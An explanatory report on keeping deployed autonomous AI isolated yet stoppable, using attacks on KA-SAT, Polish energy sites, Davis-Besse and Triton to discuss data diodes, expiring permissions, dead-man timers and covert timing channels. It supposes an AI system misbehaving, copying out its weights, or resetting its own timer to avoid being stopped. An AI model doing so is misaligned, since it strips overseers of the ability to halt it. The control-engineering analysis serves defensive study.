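# Isolation and remote control of deployed autonomous AI

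## The two requirements and why they conflict

An autonomous AI system carries out tasks without a person approving each step. Some of these systems steer vehicles or aircraft, and others are language models that write and run software on company and government networks. The operator, who runs the deployed system and is responsible for stopping it, has two requirements. The first is isolation, which means few or no network connections, so that intruders cannot get in and data cannot get out. The second is remote control, which needs a connection through which staff can watch the system and halt it when something goes wrong. These requirements conflict because an attacker, or the AI system itself, could use any such connection to cross the isolation boundary.

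Energy companies and satellite operators had this problem before AI developers did, and two attacks show how it plays out.

### Two attacks on control links

On 24 February 2022, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine began, attackers knocked tens of thousands of modems off KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network owned by the American company Viasat. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), they got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff reach a private network from outside, and moved to the segment used to manage the network. From there they sent legitimate management commands to a large number of household modems at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory, so the modems could not rejoin the network. Viasat found no tampering with the modems' software and no damage to the satellite. The attackers needed neither, because the management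 channel already let them disable modems. Britain, the EU and the US attributed the operation to Russia, according to btw.media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency*.

The German manufacturer Enercon monitored and controlled many of its wind turbines over the same satellite. Reuters reported in *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022) that Enercon lost this connection to 5,800 turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. A later Enercon release put the capacity at "more than 10 gigawatts". The turbines kept turning. In a customer notice that evwind.es reproduced, Enercon explained that they would run in automatic mode and could regulate themselves. But Enercon could not detect faults remotely, and a service team had to travel to any faulty turbine and reset it by hand. Grid operators had separate access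 and could still order the turbines to feed in less power.

Repairs took weeks. On 22 March, 677 Enercon wind farms were back online and 618 still had no link, as Windfair reported in *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. By 19 April, Enercon had reconnected over 95% of the turbines, according to Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022).

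Attackers did something similar in Poland on 29 December 2025, this time on purpose and at the sites themselves. They hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer-security response teams. They entered through internet-facing remote-access devices at the substations that connect the farms to the grid, and wrecked the controllers that carry data and commands between each farm and the local distribution company. The distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the farms, which kept generating. The national grid stayed stable, although CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation.

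On the same day, attackers also stopped part of a smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs their route. The distribution company used a private mobile data network to reach equipment at the sites it supervised. The attackers got onto that network from a wind farm they had already broken into, and they could reach the heat plant because the network was configured to let any device contact any other. There they switched industrial controllers into STOP mode and set a password that locked out the plant's staff. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded backups, so customers never lost heat, but the reset erased the controllers' logs. The plant had at first blamed the stoppage on a contractor's mistake.

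The distribution company required all traffic between its own network and a site's controller to use a simple serial protocol, which limits what an intruder can do. But it set no requirements for the administrative interface of the router that carried the traffic, and the attackers got in through that interface. CERT Polska now advises plants that do not control how a private network is set up to trust it no more than the internet.

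Neither attack involved AI. A turbine controller follows fixed rules, so its manufacturer can predict fairly well what it will do during eight weeks without supervision. Few developers could predict as well what a system that makes its own plans would do, so losing the link to such a system matters more.

### The terms

Eight terms describe how operators cut a system off, watch it and stop it.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
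|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Limiting or removing a system's network connections so that intruders cannot get in and data cannot get out. With no outside network connection at all, it is an air gap. | A power company gives its turbine controllers no route to the internet. |
| Telemetry | Data a system sends outward so that people can monitor it. | A turbine reports a fault code to the service centre. |
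| Command channel | Any path by which instructions from outside reach the system. | Enercon's staff reset turbines over a satellite link. |
| Local tripwire | A mechanism beside the system that detects a set condition and stops the system or raises an alarm without outside instructions. | A protection relay in a substation detects an electrical fault and disconnects the faulty section. |
| Stop command | A message that halts a system which would otherwise keep running. | An engineer at headquarters orders a pump to shut down. |
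| Expiring permission | An authorisation to run that lapses unless someone renews it, so that silence stops the system. | A delivery robot holds a one-hour permit and parks if no new one arrives. |
| Dead-man timer | A local clock that triggers a set action when an expected signal fails to arrive. | A train brakes when the driver has not touched a pedal for a set time. |
| Safe state | The condition a system enters when it stops or loses contact, chosen to do the least harm. | A lift that loses power clamps its brakes and stays where it is. |

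The right safe state depends on the machine and sometimes on what it is doing at the time. For example, stopping in place is safe for a lift but not for an aircraft in flight.

### Three dangers

Operators isolate and supervise AI systems because an intruder may get in, data may get out, or the system itself may misbehave.

An intruder can change what the system does, as the attackers did at the Polish heat plant. Exfiltration, in which data gets out of the system, does its harm elsewhere. An AI developer's most valuable data are usually the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines, which the original operator's stop command does not reach.

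Isolation helps against both of these. It helps much less against a system that misbehaves by itself, because it limits how far the damage spreads but lets the system carry on inside the boundary. Kenneth Biba made a similar distinction in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE study for the US Air Force on protecting military computers from sabotage. In Biba's terms, an external threat comes from one part of a computer system that feeds false data to another, invokes it improperly or alters it. An internal threat arises when the part itself is malicious or, "more likely, incorrect". Biba confined the study to external threats, arguing that rules about who may access what cannot in general deal with internal ones. He left those to program verification, which means checking in advance that the code does what its specification requires.

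That division of labour works for a small program with a clear specification. No comparable check exists for a large neural network, so its operator has to rely much more on watching it run and stopping it if necessary. Watching and stopping it both require a connection across the boundary, unless the operator's staff sit beside the machine, so the need for a connection comes from the danger that isolation handles worst.

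### What a one-way link allows

An obvious compromise is a one-way link. Nuclear plants enforce this physically with hardware called a data diode. Two sets of rules from the 1970s show why the direction matters so much.

In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published rules for secrecy. Every program and file has a security level. A program may read only files at or below its own level and write only to files at or above it. Information can therefore never move to a lower level, even if the program that handles it is hostile.

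Biba's report dealt with integrity, the assurance that a system keeps behaving as its creator intended. One example is a database of transport routes between American states. Many unimportant programs need to read it, but hardly anyone should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. A single secrecy level cannot express both conditions, so Biba gave programs and files a separate integrity level. Biba proposed three policies. The one with lasting influence, strict integrity, reverses the Bell–LaPadula rules, as Young explains in the University of Texas lecture *Modeling Integrity*. A program may read only data whose integrity is at least as high as its own, and write only to data whose integrity is no higher.

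Both sets of rules can be restated as conditions on a flow of information from A to B:

- Secrecy (Bell–LaPadula): A may send to B only if secrecy(A) ≤ secrecy(B).
- Integrity (Biba): A may send to B only if integrity(B) ≤ integrity(A).

What an operator most wants to protect determines whether they can send a stop command or receive telemetry, the two halves of oversight. If the main worry is theft of the model weights, the deployed system has high secrecy and the outside network has low secrecy, so traffic may go in but not out. The operator can send a stop command but receives no telemetry. If the main worry is sabotage, the system has high integrity and the outside network has low integrity, so traffic may go out but not in. The operator then receives telemetry but can't send a stop command.

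Biba's treatment of commands leads to the same conclusion. The 1977 report calls a request from one program to another an invocation, and a remote stop command is one. The secrecy rules let a program invoke another at its own level or higher. Under the first of Biba's integrity policies, a program may invoke only others at its own level or lower, so an untrusted outsider cannot give orders to a trusted system. MITRE adds a general requirement that the invoking program should not learn whether its request succeeded. An operator with an inward-only link is in that position, because they can send the stop command but cannot receive a reply confirming that the system has stopped.

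Many AI systems need both secrecy and integrity protection, because their weights are valuable and their actions have consequences. If the system ranks high on both scales and the outside ranks low on both, the secrecy rule blocks everything going out and the integrity rule blocks everything coming in. Applying both rules strictly therefore requires an air gap.

Operators can soften this result in two ways. The first is to make exceptions for particular messages. A person or device then has to check each message, and the security of the whole arrangement depends on that check. The rules don't help operators choose the exceptions because they ignore quantity, so a one-bit alarm and a complete copy of the weights count equally as outward flows. In practice the difference is enormous, so the second way is to keep the permitted messages very small.

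Alternatively, operators can extend the boundary to include the human supervisors. Traffic between equally protected systems is allowed in both directions, so a control room on the same protected network can watch and command freely. In *Death by AI*, Falco (2020) proposed something like this for the vehicles, drones and energy systems of an automated city. They would share a network separate from the internet, with built-in safety functions such as detecting conflicting commands and bringing a system to a controlled failure. Falco offered these functions as a basis for discussion, did not estimate their cost, and acknowledged that attackers have crossed air gaps before. The Polish heat plant suggests another difficulty, which is that a private network joining many sites is only as secure as the least secure of them. Falco's network would join thousands of machines from different manufacturers,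 and anyone who took over the controlled-failure function could use it to stop them all.

### When the link goes silent

A stop command and an expiring permission give the operator much the same power while the link works, but their effects differ when someone interferes with the link.

If an attacker blocks the link, a system that waits for a stop command keeps running, while one that needs its permission renewed stops when the permission expires. An attacker who can forge messages can instead halt the first system when it should be running, as happened at the heat plant, or keep renewing the second system's permission after its operator has decided to stop it.

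Blocking a message is usually easier than forging one, because blocking takes only a radio jammer or a cut cable, while forging a properly signed message takes the signing key or control of the machine that holds it. This favours the expiring permission when the main danger is that the system keeps running, but counts against it when people depend on the system, because an attacker can switch the system off just by jamming a signal.

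When the attack on the KA-SAT modems cut their remote link, Enercon's turbines kept running by default, which was the right behaviour for a power supply. If each turbine had needed an hourly permit over KA-SAT, the attack would have taken up to 11 gigawatts of wind capacity off the European grid within the hour. On 22 March, 26 days after the attack, 618 wind farms still had no link, so even a 26-day permit would have run out at nearly half of the farms unless staff had gone there to renew it.

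The operator has to choose a lifetime, T, for each permission. After the operator stops renewing it, the system can keep running for up to T. A shorter T therefore halts a dangerous system sooner, but it also makes false alarms more likely, because any outage longer than T will halt a system that has nothing wrong with it. An operator who needs to be able to stop a dangerous system within minutes has to accept that a few minutes of lost contact will also stop a healthy one.

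An expiring permission also depends on local equipment. A dead-man timer has to count down and put the system into its safe state, and it is useless if the AI system can reset it or change its clock. The integrity rule still applies, since a renewal is a message from outside, but that message can be very short, and a technician can carry it in by hand where no network exists. Proposals for AI chips with expiring licences build on this idea. An expiring permission does not provide telemetry, so the operator can be fairly confident that the system will stop and still know nothing about what it did beforehand.

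### One law that asks for both

The European Union's AI Act imposes both requirements on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those in critical infrastructure. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that develop these systems or put them on the market must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to monitor the system, detect anomalies, override its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

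The next article, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, sets out the security duties. High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also guard against attacks on confidentiality. Article 15 thus covers intrusions and data leaks, while Article 14 covers a system that misbehaves. Neither article specifies which takes priority if a provider cannot fully satisfy both. Article 15 does give providers some flexibility, since it calls for security measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a way to make a system robust.

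Providers do not have to comply with either article yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed both. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. For machinery, the Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery regulation by that same date.

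Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The Commission may also limit how Articles 14 and 15 apply to some AI in regulated products, where the law for that sector protects people at least as well.

Article 14 does not require the stop button to work from a distance. Where someone is always near the machine, a button on its casing may be enough, and it adds no network connection that the provider would have to secure under Article 15. At an unstaffed substation or in a driverless car, nobody is there to press the button, so the provider has to either open a command channel and defend it or build in a mechanism that stops the system without one.

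## Nuclear plants monitored through one-way links

On 25 January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer disabled two monitoring systems at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio for several hours. The worm was not aimed at the plant. It spread between machines running a Microsoft database program. Each infected machine sent 376-byte packets to random internet addresses, and a single packet was enough to infect a vulnerable machine.

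Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, had a corporate firewall that blocked such packets. But a consultant who supplied one of the company's applications used a T1 line, a dedicated data connection, that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. In a notice to other reactor operators, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2003) traced the worm from the consultant's company through this line into the corporate network, and then into the plant's network.

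The flood of packets stopped the plant's computers from communicating. By 4:50 p.m. staff had lost the Safety Parameter Display System, a panel that shows the reactor's most important readings, and by 5:13 p.m. they had lost the plant process computer. The panel was down for 4 hours 50 minutes and the computer for 6 hours 9 minutes. Operators use both systems to follow pressure and temperature during an accident, according to CBS News, although neither is formally classified as safety equipment.

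The worm did not affect the plant's control and protection functions. According to a news report reposted by Information Security News, the reactor had also been offline since early 2002, when workers found a hole in its steel head, and an analogue backup for the display panel kept working. If the reactor had been running, operators would have had to rely on the backup that evening.

Poor communication between departments contributed to the failure. In February 2002 the NRC had warned plant owners about outside connections that bypass network protection. FirstEnergy's IT staff dealt with the warning but didn't tell the engineers who ran the plant's computers. Those engineers also didn't know that Microsoft had released a patch for the database flaw six months before the infection. Afterwards FirstEnergy put a firewall between the corporate and plant networks and began to document every external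 connection.

A firewall still lets some traffic in. The stricter option is to block all inward traffic, and the NRC already expected this for the most important equipment. Its regulations required safety-related systems "to be isolated or have send-only communication", according to a commission statement quoted by OODA Loop (2003). A send-only link would have blocked Slammer, but a one-way link into the plant would have let it through, because Slammer needed no reply from the machines it infected.

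### Where the US rules call for one-way flow

The NRC adopted a cybersecurity rule for reactors, 10 CFR 73.54, in March 2009. The rule (eCFR, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*) requires plant owners to provide "high assurance" that their computers for safety, security and emergency preparedness, and any support systems that could affect them, can withstand cyberattacks up to the "design basis threat", the level of attack that the NRC requires a plant to defend against. Owners must also be able to detect an attack, respond to it and recover. The rule does not mention one-way links.

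In January 2010 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 5.71, which describes one acceptable way to comply with its cybersecurity rule. Plant owners may propose a different method if they can show that it meets the rule. The guide sorts a plant's digital equipment into levels, with safety and security systems at the top, level 4. Data may flow only from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, and equipment at a lower level may not start communication with equipment at a higher one. This follows Biba's integrity rule, since information moves only from more trusted machines to less trusted ones.

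The guide also asks owners to confirm at least once a year that each protective measure is still in place, and to check that nobody has connected unauthorised equipment. These checks matter as much as the one-way hardware, because a forgotten line like the consultant's would bypass a one-way link just as it bypassed the firewall. In 2017, NRC inspectors began a final round of visits to verify that plants had fully implemented their programmes.

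The NRC may soon loosen the requirements. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance", two standards the commission has treated as equivalent since 2016. The accompanying revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71 would cut about 19% of the guide's security controls, on the grounds that they concern general good practice more than plant safety. Applicants for new reactors could also choose a newer cybersecurity rule that scales protection to the harm an attack could cause. *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), an NRC schedule from February, listed 23 November 2026 as the final rule's publication date.

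### How a data diode works

A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction, so no software flaw can reverse it. A firewall can also block one direction, but it does so in software, and an attacker who finds a flaw in that software can change the firewall's rules. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) points out that AI is making such flaws faster to find.

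A temperature reading from a reactor would cross a typical diode like this:

1. A computer on the plant network, the sending proxy, collects the reading from the plant's equipment. This exchange can be two-way because it stays inside the plant.
2. The proxy copies the reading into packets that need no answer.
3. A transmitter turns the packets into pulses of light and sends them down an optical fibre.
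4. A receiver at the far end turns the light back into packets. No transmitter points back towards the plant, so nothing can travel the other way.
5. A second computer, the receiving proxy, stores the reading on the business network. Engineers there query this copy and never contact the plant's own equipment.

The proxies are necessary because ordinary network equipment needs replies at several stages. When two devices are first connected, they negotiate a speed. The sender then broadcasts a request for the hardware address that belongs to the receiver's internet address. Most applications then use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), in which the sender requests a connection and waits for the receiver to accept before sending data. All three exchanges fail across a diode. Engineers therefore either enter the hardware address by hand or broadcast to every device on the link, and they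 use the simpler User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which sends packets without waiting for an answer and which Slammer also used to spread.

Peter Story, of Clark University, and Gert-Jan den Besten, of the Dutch Ministry of Defence, built a diode from parts that cost about $70 in the spring of 2025. Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000. They used two media converters, which are small boxes that connect copper network cable to optical fibre, and a splitter that divides a light beam in two. The sending converter works only if light reaches its receiving port, so one branch of the splitter feeds its signal back to it. The other branch goes to the receiving converter, whose transmitter Story and den Besten covered with electrical tape.

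The tape stops a remote attacker, who cannot peel it off, but it would not stop someone in the room with a spare fibre. A nuclear plant would therefore want a receiver with no transmitter, in a locked cabinet. The two prices also cover different things. For example, OPSWAT (2024), a document written for a formal security evaluation, describes a commercial product with separate sending and receiving appliances, each with its own software.

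### Packets that never arrive

On an ordinary connection, the receiver requests missing packets again. A receiver behind a diode cannot send that request, so even a tiny loss rate can ruin a large file.

Suppose a plant sends a 1 GB file of sensor records as about 714,000 packets of 1,400 bytes each. If each packet is lost independently with probability p, all n packets arrive with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). At a loss rate of 1 in 100,000, about 7 packets are lost on average, and the complete file arrives only 0.08% of the time.

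The simplest remedy is to send every packet twice. A packet is lost only if both copies go missing, which has probability p², or 1 in 10 billion. The file then arrives whole 99.99% of the time.

That calculation assumes independent losses, but Story and den Besten found that real losses come in clusters. They sent random data through their diode in batches of one gigabit (125 MB), usually 10,000 times for each combination of settings, and compared what left with what arrived. In their main tests on Linux, 99.99% of the missing packets had crossed the fibre safely, but the receiving computer discarded them because the program reading them was too slow. Incoming packets wait in a buffer, which holds 213 kB by default on Linux and fills in less than two milliseconds at one gigabit per second. If the program pauses for longer than that, for instance to write to disk, the computer drops whatever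 arrives until the program catches up.

Which remedies work depends on whether packet losses are clustered. The table compares independent losses with losses in runs of ten consecutive packets, both at an average rate of 1 in 100,000.

| How the plant sends the file | Arrives whole, independent losses | Arrives whole, runs of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Each packet once | 0.08% | 49% |
| Each packet twice, copies next to each other | 99.99% | 24% |
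| Each packet twice, copies 100 packets apart | 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

If the copies are next to each other, a run of ten consecutive losses removes both copies of at least four packets. Duplication then does more harm than good, because doubling the number of packets also doubles the number of such runs. The copies have to be further apart than the longest likely run.

Story and den Besten's own program, pydiode, sends a block of 100 packets and then repeats the whole block. With repetition on, none of its 10,000 transfers per setting failed. Netcat, a common networking tool with no protection against packet loss, delivered 93.89% of its transfers intact. Lidi, an open-source program from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, adds repair data that the receiver can use to reconstruct missing packets. It delivered 99.29% of transfers intact with its default of 2% repair data and 100% with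 50%.

Speeding up the receiving program also helps, sometimes more than slowing the sender. Story and den Besten wrote a small test program that read packets and wrote them out in sequence. It completed 99.11% of transfers at one gigabit per second but only 32.62% at half that speed, contrary to earlier advice that slower is safer. When they moved the writing to a separate thread, which runs alongside the reading, every transfer at the lower speed succeeded.

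These results are encouraging but do not show that a $70 diode is ready for a reactor. After 10,000 transfers without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a plant that sent one such file every minute might lose one every two or three days. Some of the test computers, Apple Mac minis, also crashed after 35 to 71 hours of continuous transfers. Commercial vendors do not publish reliability figures, so nobody can say whether their more expensive products do better.

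A few lost packets matter less in live monitoring than in a file transfer, because a new temperature reading soon replaces the missing one. The receiving proxy can use packet numbers to spot gaps and raise an alarm if nothing arrives for, say, ten seconds. But the alarm doesn't show whether the reactor's sensors, the sending proxy or the fibre has failed. A diode also doesn't check that the readings are true, so an intruder who already controls the sending proxy can transmit normal temperatures while the real ones climb.

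### Letting only acknowledgements back

Letting acknowledgements back through the link could fix the reliability problem, but it could also leak information, even if each one only confirms that a message arrived. A hostile program on the receiving side can vary the timing, for instance by acknowledging quickly for a 1 and slowly for a 0, to pass information to an accomplice on the sending side. Security researchers call this a covert timing channel.

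In 1993, Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory proposed a device called the Pump to narrow this channel. They proposed it for military networks in which a less secret system, Low, sends messages to a more secret one, High, and no secrets may come back. The Pump stores each message from Low and passes it on to High, which sends its acknowledgement only to the Pump. The Pump then sends Low a separate acknowledgement after a random delay. The average delay follows a running average of how long High has recently taken to accept messages.

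The Pump has to account for High's speed. If it acknowledged every message immediately while High was slow, its memory would fill up and it would have to drop messages or make Low wait. Basing the delay before each acknowledgment on High's average speed slows Low down before the memory fills, but it leaves a small leak because a hostile program in High can still shift the average.

A Pump can protect large secrets much better than small ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose High normally takes one second per message and the Pump averages over the last 30. If the hostile program takes an extra second over one message, the average moves by a thirtieth of a second. Low cannot detect that change, because the random delays vary by about a second. To send a readable signal, the program has to stay slow for around 30 messages, which takes a minute at two seconds each. At one bit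 per minute, leaking a terabyte of model weights would take about 15 million years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four hours. If the system handled messages a thousand times faster, the weights would still take 15,000 years, but the key would take only 15 seconds.

A nuclear plant would use a Pump the other way round, with the plant as the sender. The main worry would then be that outsiders could influence the plant through the acknowledgements. They could slow its telemetry by accepting it slowly, but they could not send it a command. But the Pump has a working connection in each direction, so the plant would, unlike with a diode, depend on the Pump's software having no exploitable flaws.

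### Two diodes in opposite directions

An operator who needs to send instructions as well as receive data can add a second diode that points inward. Although each diode is still one-way, a request can then go in through one and the answer can come out through the other. With suitable proxies, the pair could even carry a remote login session.

Separate inward and outward paths make an attack harder. New Zealand's GCSB, the government's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, notes in its security manual that an attacker can't easily use the same path both to launch an attack and to get information out. But an attacker doesn't need to see the result of a destructive command, so the arrangement's safety depends on what the inward messages can make the plant do.

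Suppose the inward diode accepts only a two-bit code, which allows four messages: do nothing, resend the last hour of records, send more detailed readings, and shut down. A simple filter can discard everything else, and the plant's engineers can test what each message does. An attacker who took over the machine outside could at worst force an unnecessary shutdown. If the software inside remembers earlier messages, the engineers also have to test sequences. Ten messages in a row give about a million combinations, which a computer can still test.

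A single 1,400-byte packet, by contrast, has 2^11,200 possible contents, too many to test. If the inward diode carries software updates, they can change the plant's behaviour in any way, and the diode hardware adds very little safety. This is why the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2021) lists content filters alongside diodes as common components of links between networks of different sensitivity. Fixed-format messages, which it gives as one use for such links, are the easiest to filter.

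### What the plant gives up

With only an outward diode, nobody outside the plant can stop the reactor, change a setting, restart a crashed computer or install a patch, so staff on site have to do all of this. Nuclear plants can work this way because licensed operators are at the controls whenever the reactor runs, and automatic equipment shuts the reactor down if certain readings leave their safe range.

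Outside experts can still help by phone. An engineer at headquarters who notices a worrying trend in the telemetry can call the control room. The call is also a path into the plant, but the operator who answers can check the advice against the instruments before acting on it. The operator's judgement replaces the filter on an inward diode. It is slower than a filter but can handle many more situations, although a persuasive caller might mislead the operator.

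Repairs are more awkward because someone has to carry new software in on a USB drive or laptop. Story and den Besten describe this as cumbersome and insecure, since the drive itself can carry malware. NRC guidance asks plants to have procedures for receiving, storing and reusing such media, and to assess each change to an important system before making it. Staff also have to find out that a patch exists, which the engineers at Davis-Besse failed to do.

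Few other industries could afford to combine one-way links with a permanent crew at every site. The US had 103 nuclear plants in 2003, by CBS News's count, and each was valuable enough to justify the expense. If Enercon could only receive data from its wind turbines, it would have to send someone to the turbine for every reset it now does remotely, as it did after the KA-SAT attack.

Some new reactors may not have a full crew either. The NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft guide for the newer cybersecurity rule, discusses remote operation, autonomous operation and AI. It suggests data diodes as one way to limit the boundary of a protected zone, but allows for cases where remote access, control or monitoring "may be necessary". In those cases, the owner should specify the conditions that allow the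 connection and make sure it gives an attacker no path at any stage of the accident and intrusion scenarios analysed for the plant.

This standard is demanding for remote control because a remote stop command has to enter the plant, and the owner has to show that nobody could misuse the path it takes. That seems possible for a two-bit code, but it would be much harder for the full set of remote controls that a reactor without operators on site would probably need.

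### Guidance for AI in industrial plants

Companies in many industries are connecting AI to operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. A model that predicts pump failures, for example, needs a steady supply of sensor data and often runs in a cloud data centre. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance advises owners to have the plant push the necessary data or summaries outward, or pass them through an intermediary, rather than give an outside AI system standing access to the plant's network. It also advises keeping people responsible for safety and not letting large language models make safety decisions.

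A link that only carries data out of the plant works well for AI that gives advice, because a person can read the prediction and decide whether to send a technician. AI outside the plant cannot operate the equipment over such a link, because its commands could not get in. An owner who wants AI to run the equipment can place the model inside the boundary and send its telemetry out through the one-way link. Supervisors elsewhere could then see the model make a mistake, but they would have to phone someone at the plant to stop it.

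In January 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and international partners published more general advice, *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology*. It recommends that equipment inside the plant start every connection with the outside, so that no port is open to incoming requests. This would have kept Slammer out, because the worm could only infect servers that accepted unsolicited packets on one port.

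Even when a plant computer opens the connection, ordinary TCP lets data flow in both directions, so an attacker who controls the machine at the other end can send malicious replies. Only a diode or similar hardware rules out such replies. The plant is still safer than it would be with an open port, because the attacker first has to take over a machine that the plant already contacts. But that is roughly what happened at Davis-Besse, where the worm came through a trusted supplier.

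The NCSC also tells operators to plan how they would cut their outside connections during an attack. A plant that sends its telemetry out through a diode can close every inward path and still let supervisors monitor it. If its staff rely on a cloud AI service, they also need to know how to run the plant without the service's advice, which stops once the inward paths are closed.

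## The 2017 Triton attack on a plant's local safety shutdown

A nuclear plant can operate without remote control partly because automatic equipment shuts the reactor down when certain readings leave their safe range. Refineries and chemical plants have similar equipment, called a safety instrumented system, which is the most developed kind of local tripwire. In 2017 attackers used malware now known as Triton to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi refinery and petrochemical complex.

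### How a safety instrumented system works

Lundteigen's *Safety Instrumented Systems* (2026), lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides such a system into sensors, a logic solver and final elements. The logic solver is a controller that compares the sensors' readings with preset limits. The final elements are the valves, motors and switches that carry out the shutdown. If the pressure in a tank keeps rising, a typical system responds like this:

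1. A sensor that serves only the safety system sends the pressure to the logic solver.
2. At a "high" limit, an alarm alerts the operators, who may still have time to correct the problem.
3. At a "high high" limit, the logic solver switches off the signal that holds a shutdown valve open.
4. A spring closes the valve.

The valve stays open only while the signal lasts, so a power cut or a severed wire also closes it. Engineers call this design fail-safe. It works like a permission that expires after a fraction of a second unless renewed.

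The plant's ordinary control system adjusts the pressure from minute to minute, and a fault in that system may have caused the emergency. The safety system therefore needs its own sensors, logic solver and final elements. Large plants often have several safety systems, such as one that closes valves around a single unit and another that cuts power to the whole site, so that one broken logic solver does not disable them all.

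Shutdown is the usual safe state for a refinery, but some chemical plants have to keep running until a reaction has finished, and a nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water flowing.

### Missed emergencies and needless trips

A safety system may have nothing to do for years, so a broken sensor can go unnoticed until someone tests it or an emergency occurs. Lundteigen's *Reliability Analysis* shows how to calculate the risk. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that the system's self-checks miss, and T the time between tests. The probability that a sensor has failed by time t after its last test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. It rises from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next, so on average:

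**Probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2**

For a sensor with 10⁻⁶ such failures per hour and a test every year (8,760 hours), the result is 0.0044, so the sensor would miss about one emergency in 230. Testing it twice a year would halve that probability, although the sensor would break just as often.

The opposite error is a needless trip, in which the system shuts down a healthy plant. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists the consequences as lost production, stress on equipment and hazards while staff restart the plant. Fail-safe design makes needless trips more common, because a loose wire triggers the same shutdown as a real emergency.

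Engineers can reduce both errors by installing several sensors and letting them vote. The table uses the failure rate and yearly test from the example above. The figures for needless trips are invented and assume that each sensor gives a false "high high" reading once every ten years and that staff repair it within a day. The table also assumes that 5% of failures affect all the sensors at once. Lundteigen gives 1% to 10% as the typical range for dangerous failures.

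| Sensors | Emergencies missed | Needless trips |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 230 | Every 10 years |
| Two, either can stop the plant | 1 in 4,100 | Every 5 years |
| Two, both must agree | 1 in 120 | About every 200 years |
| Three, any two must agree | 1 in 3,500 | About every 200 years |

Two-out-of-three voting does well on both counts, and PTQ (2024), a refining-industry magazine, recommends it for that reason. In this example, about three-quarters of the emergencies it still misses come from failures with a shared cause, such as a design flaw common to all three sensors, so a fourth sensor of the same type would help little. An attacker who can reprogram the logic solver is also a shared cause, but failure rates measured from worn-out parts don't include attacks.

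### The attack on Petro Rabigh

Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), written for the US Department of Energy, identifies the target as Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea coast. By May 2017, attackers had entered its corporate network through a poorly configured firewall. They then moved into the network that ran the plant and reached a workstation that engineers used for the safety controllers.

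The controllers were Triconex models made by Schneider Electric, and each had a physical key switch that engineers turn to "program" to load new instructions over the network. According to E&E News, an energy news outlet, the attackers could overwrite only controllers that staff had left in that mode, and they compromised at least six. The host of the podcast Darknet Diaries blames laziness for the keys being left in that position, since the controllers were a ten-minute walk from the control room, but the investigators may not share that view.

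In early June the malware accidentally tripped one controller, and the refinery stopped for a week. Schneider's specialists tested the controller on site and again in their laboratory, and concluded that a mechanical fault had caused the trip. The refinery restarted with the attackers still inside its network.

At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six controllers shut the plant down. The engineers in the control room had seen nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. Investigators later found that a check comparing program code between the controllers' redundant processors had failed. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware.

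The outage lasted ten days. Idaho National Laboratory estimates the lost revenue at $938,000, which seems far too low for a complete shutdown. E&E News puts the company's annual sales at more than $9 billion, or about $1 million an hour. It also reports that only part of the complex went offline, which may explain some of the gap.

The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute. In the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, prosecutors allege that an employee of the institute and others designed the malware to let the refinery run unsafely while it appeared normal. The attackers' immediate aim is unclear. Sources told E&E News that the attackers had not meant to trip the plant in August and wanted to keep their access for later.

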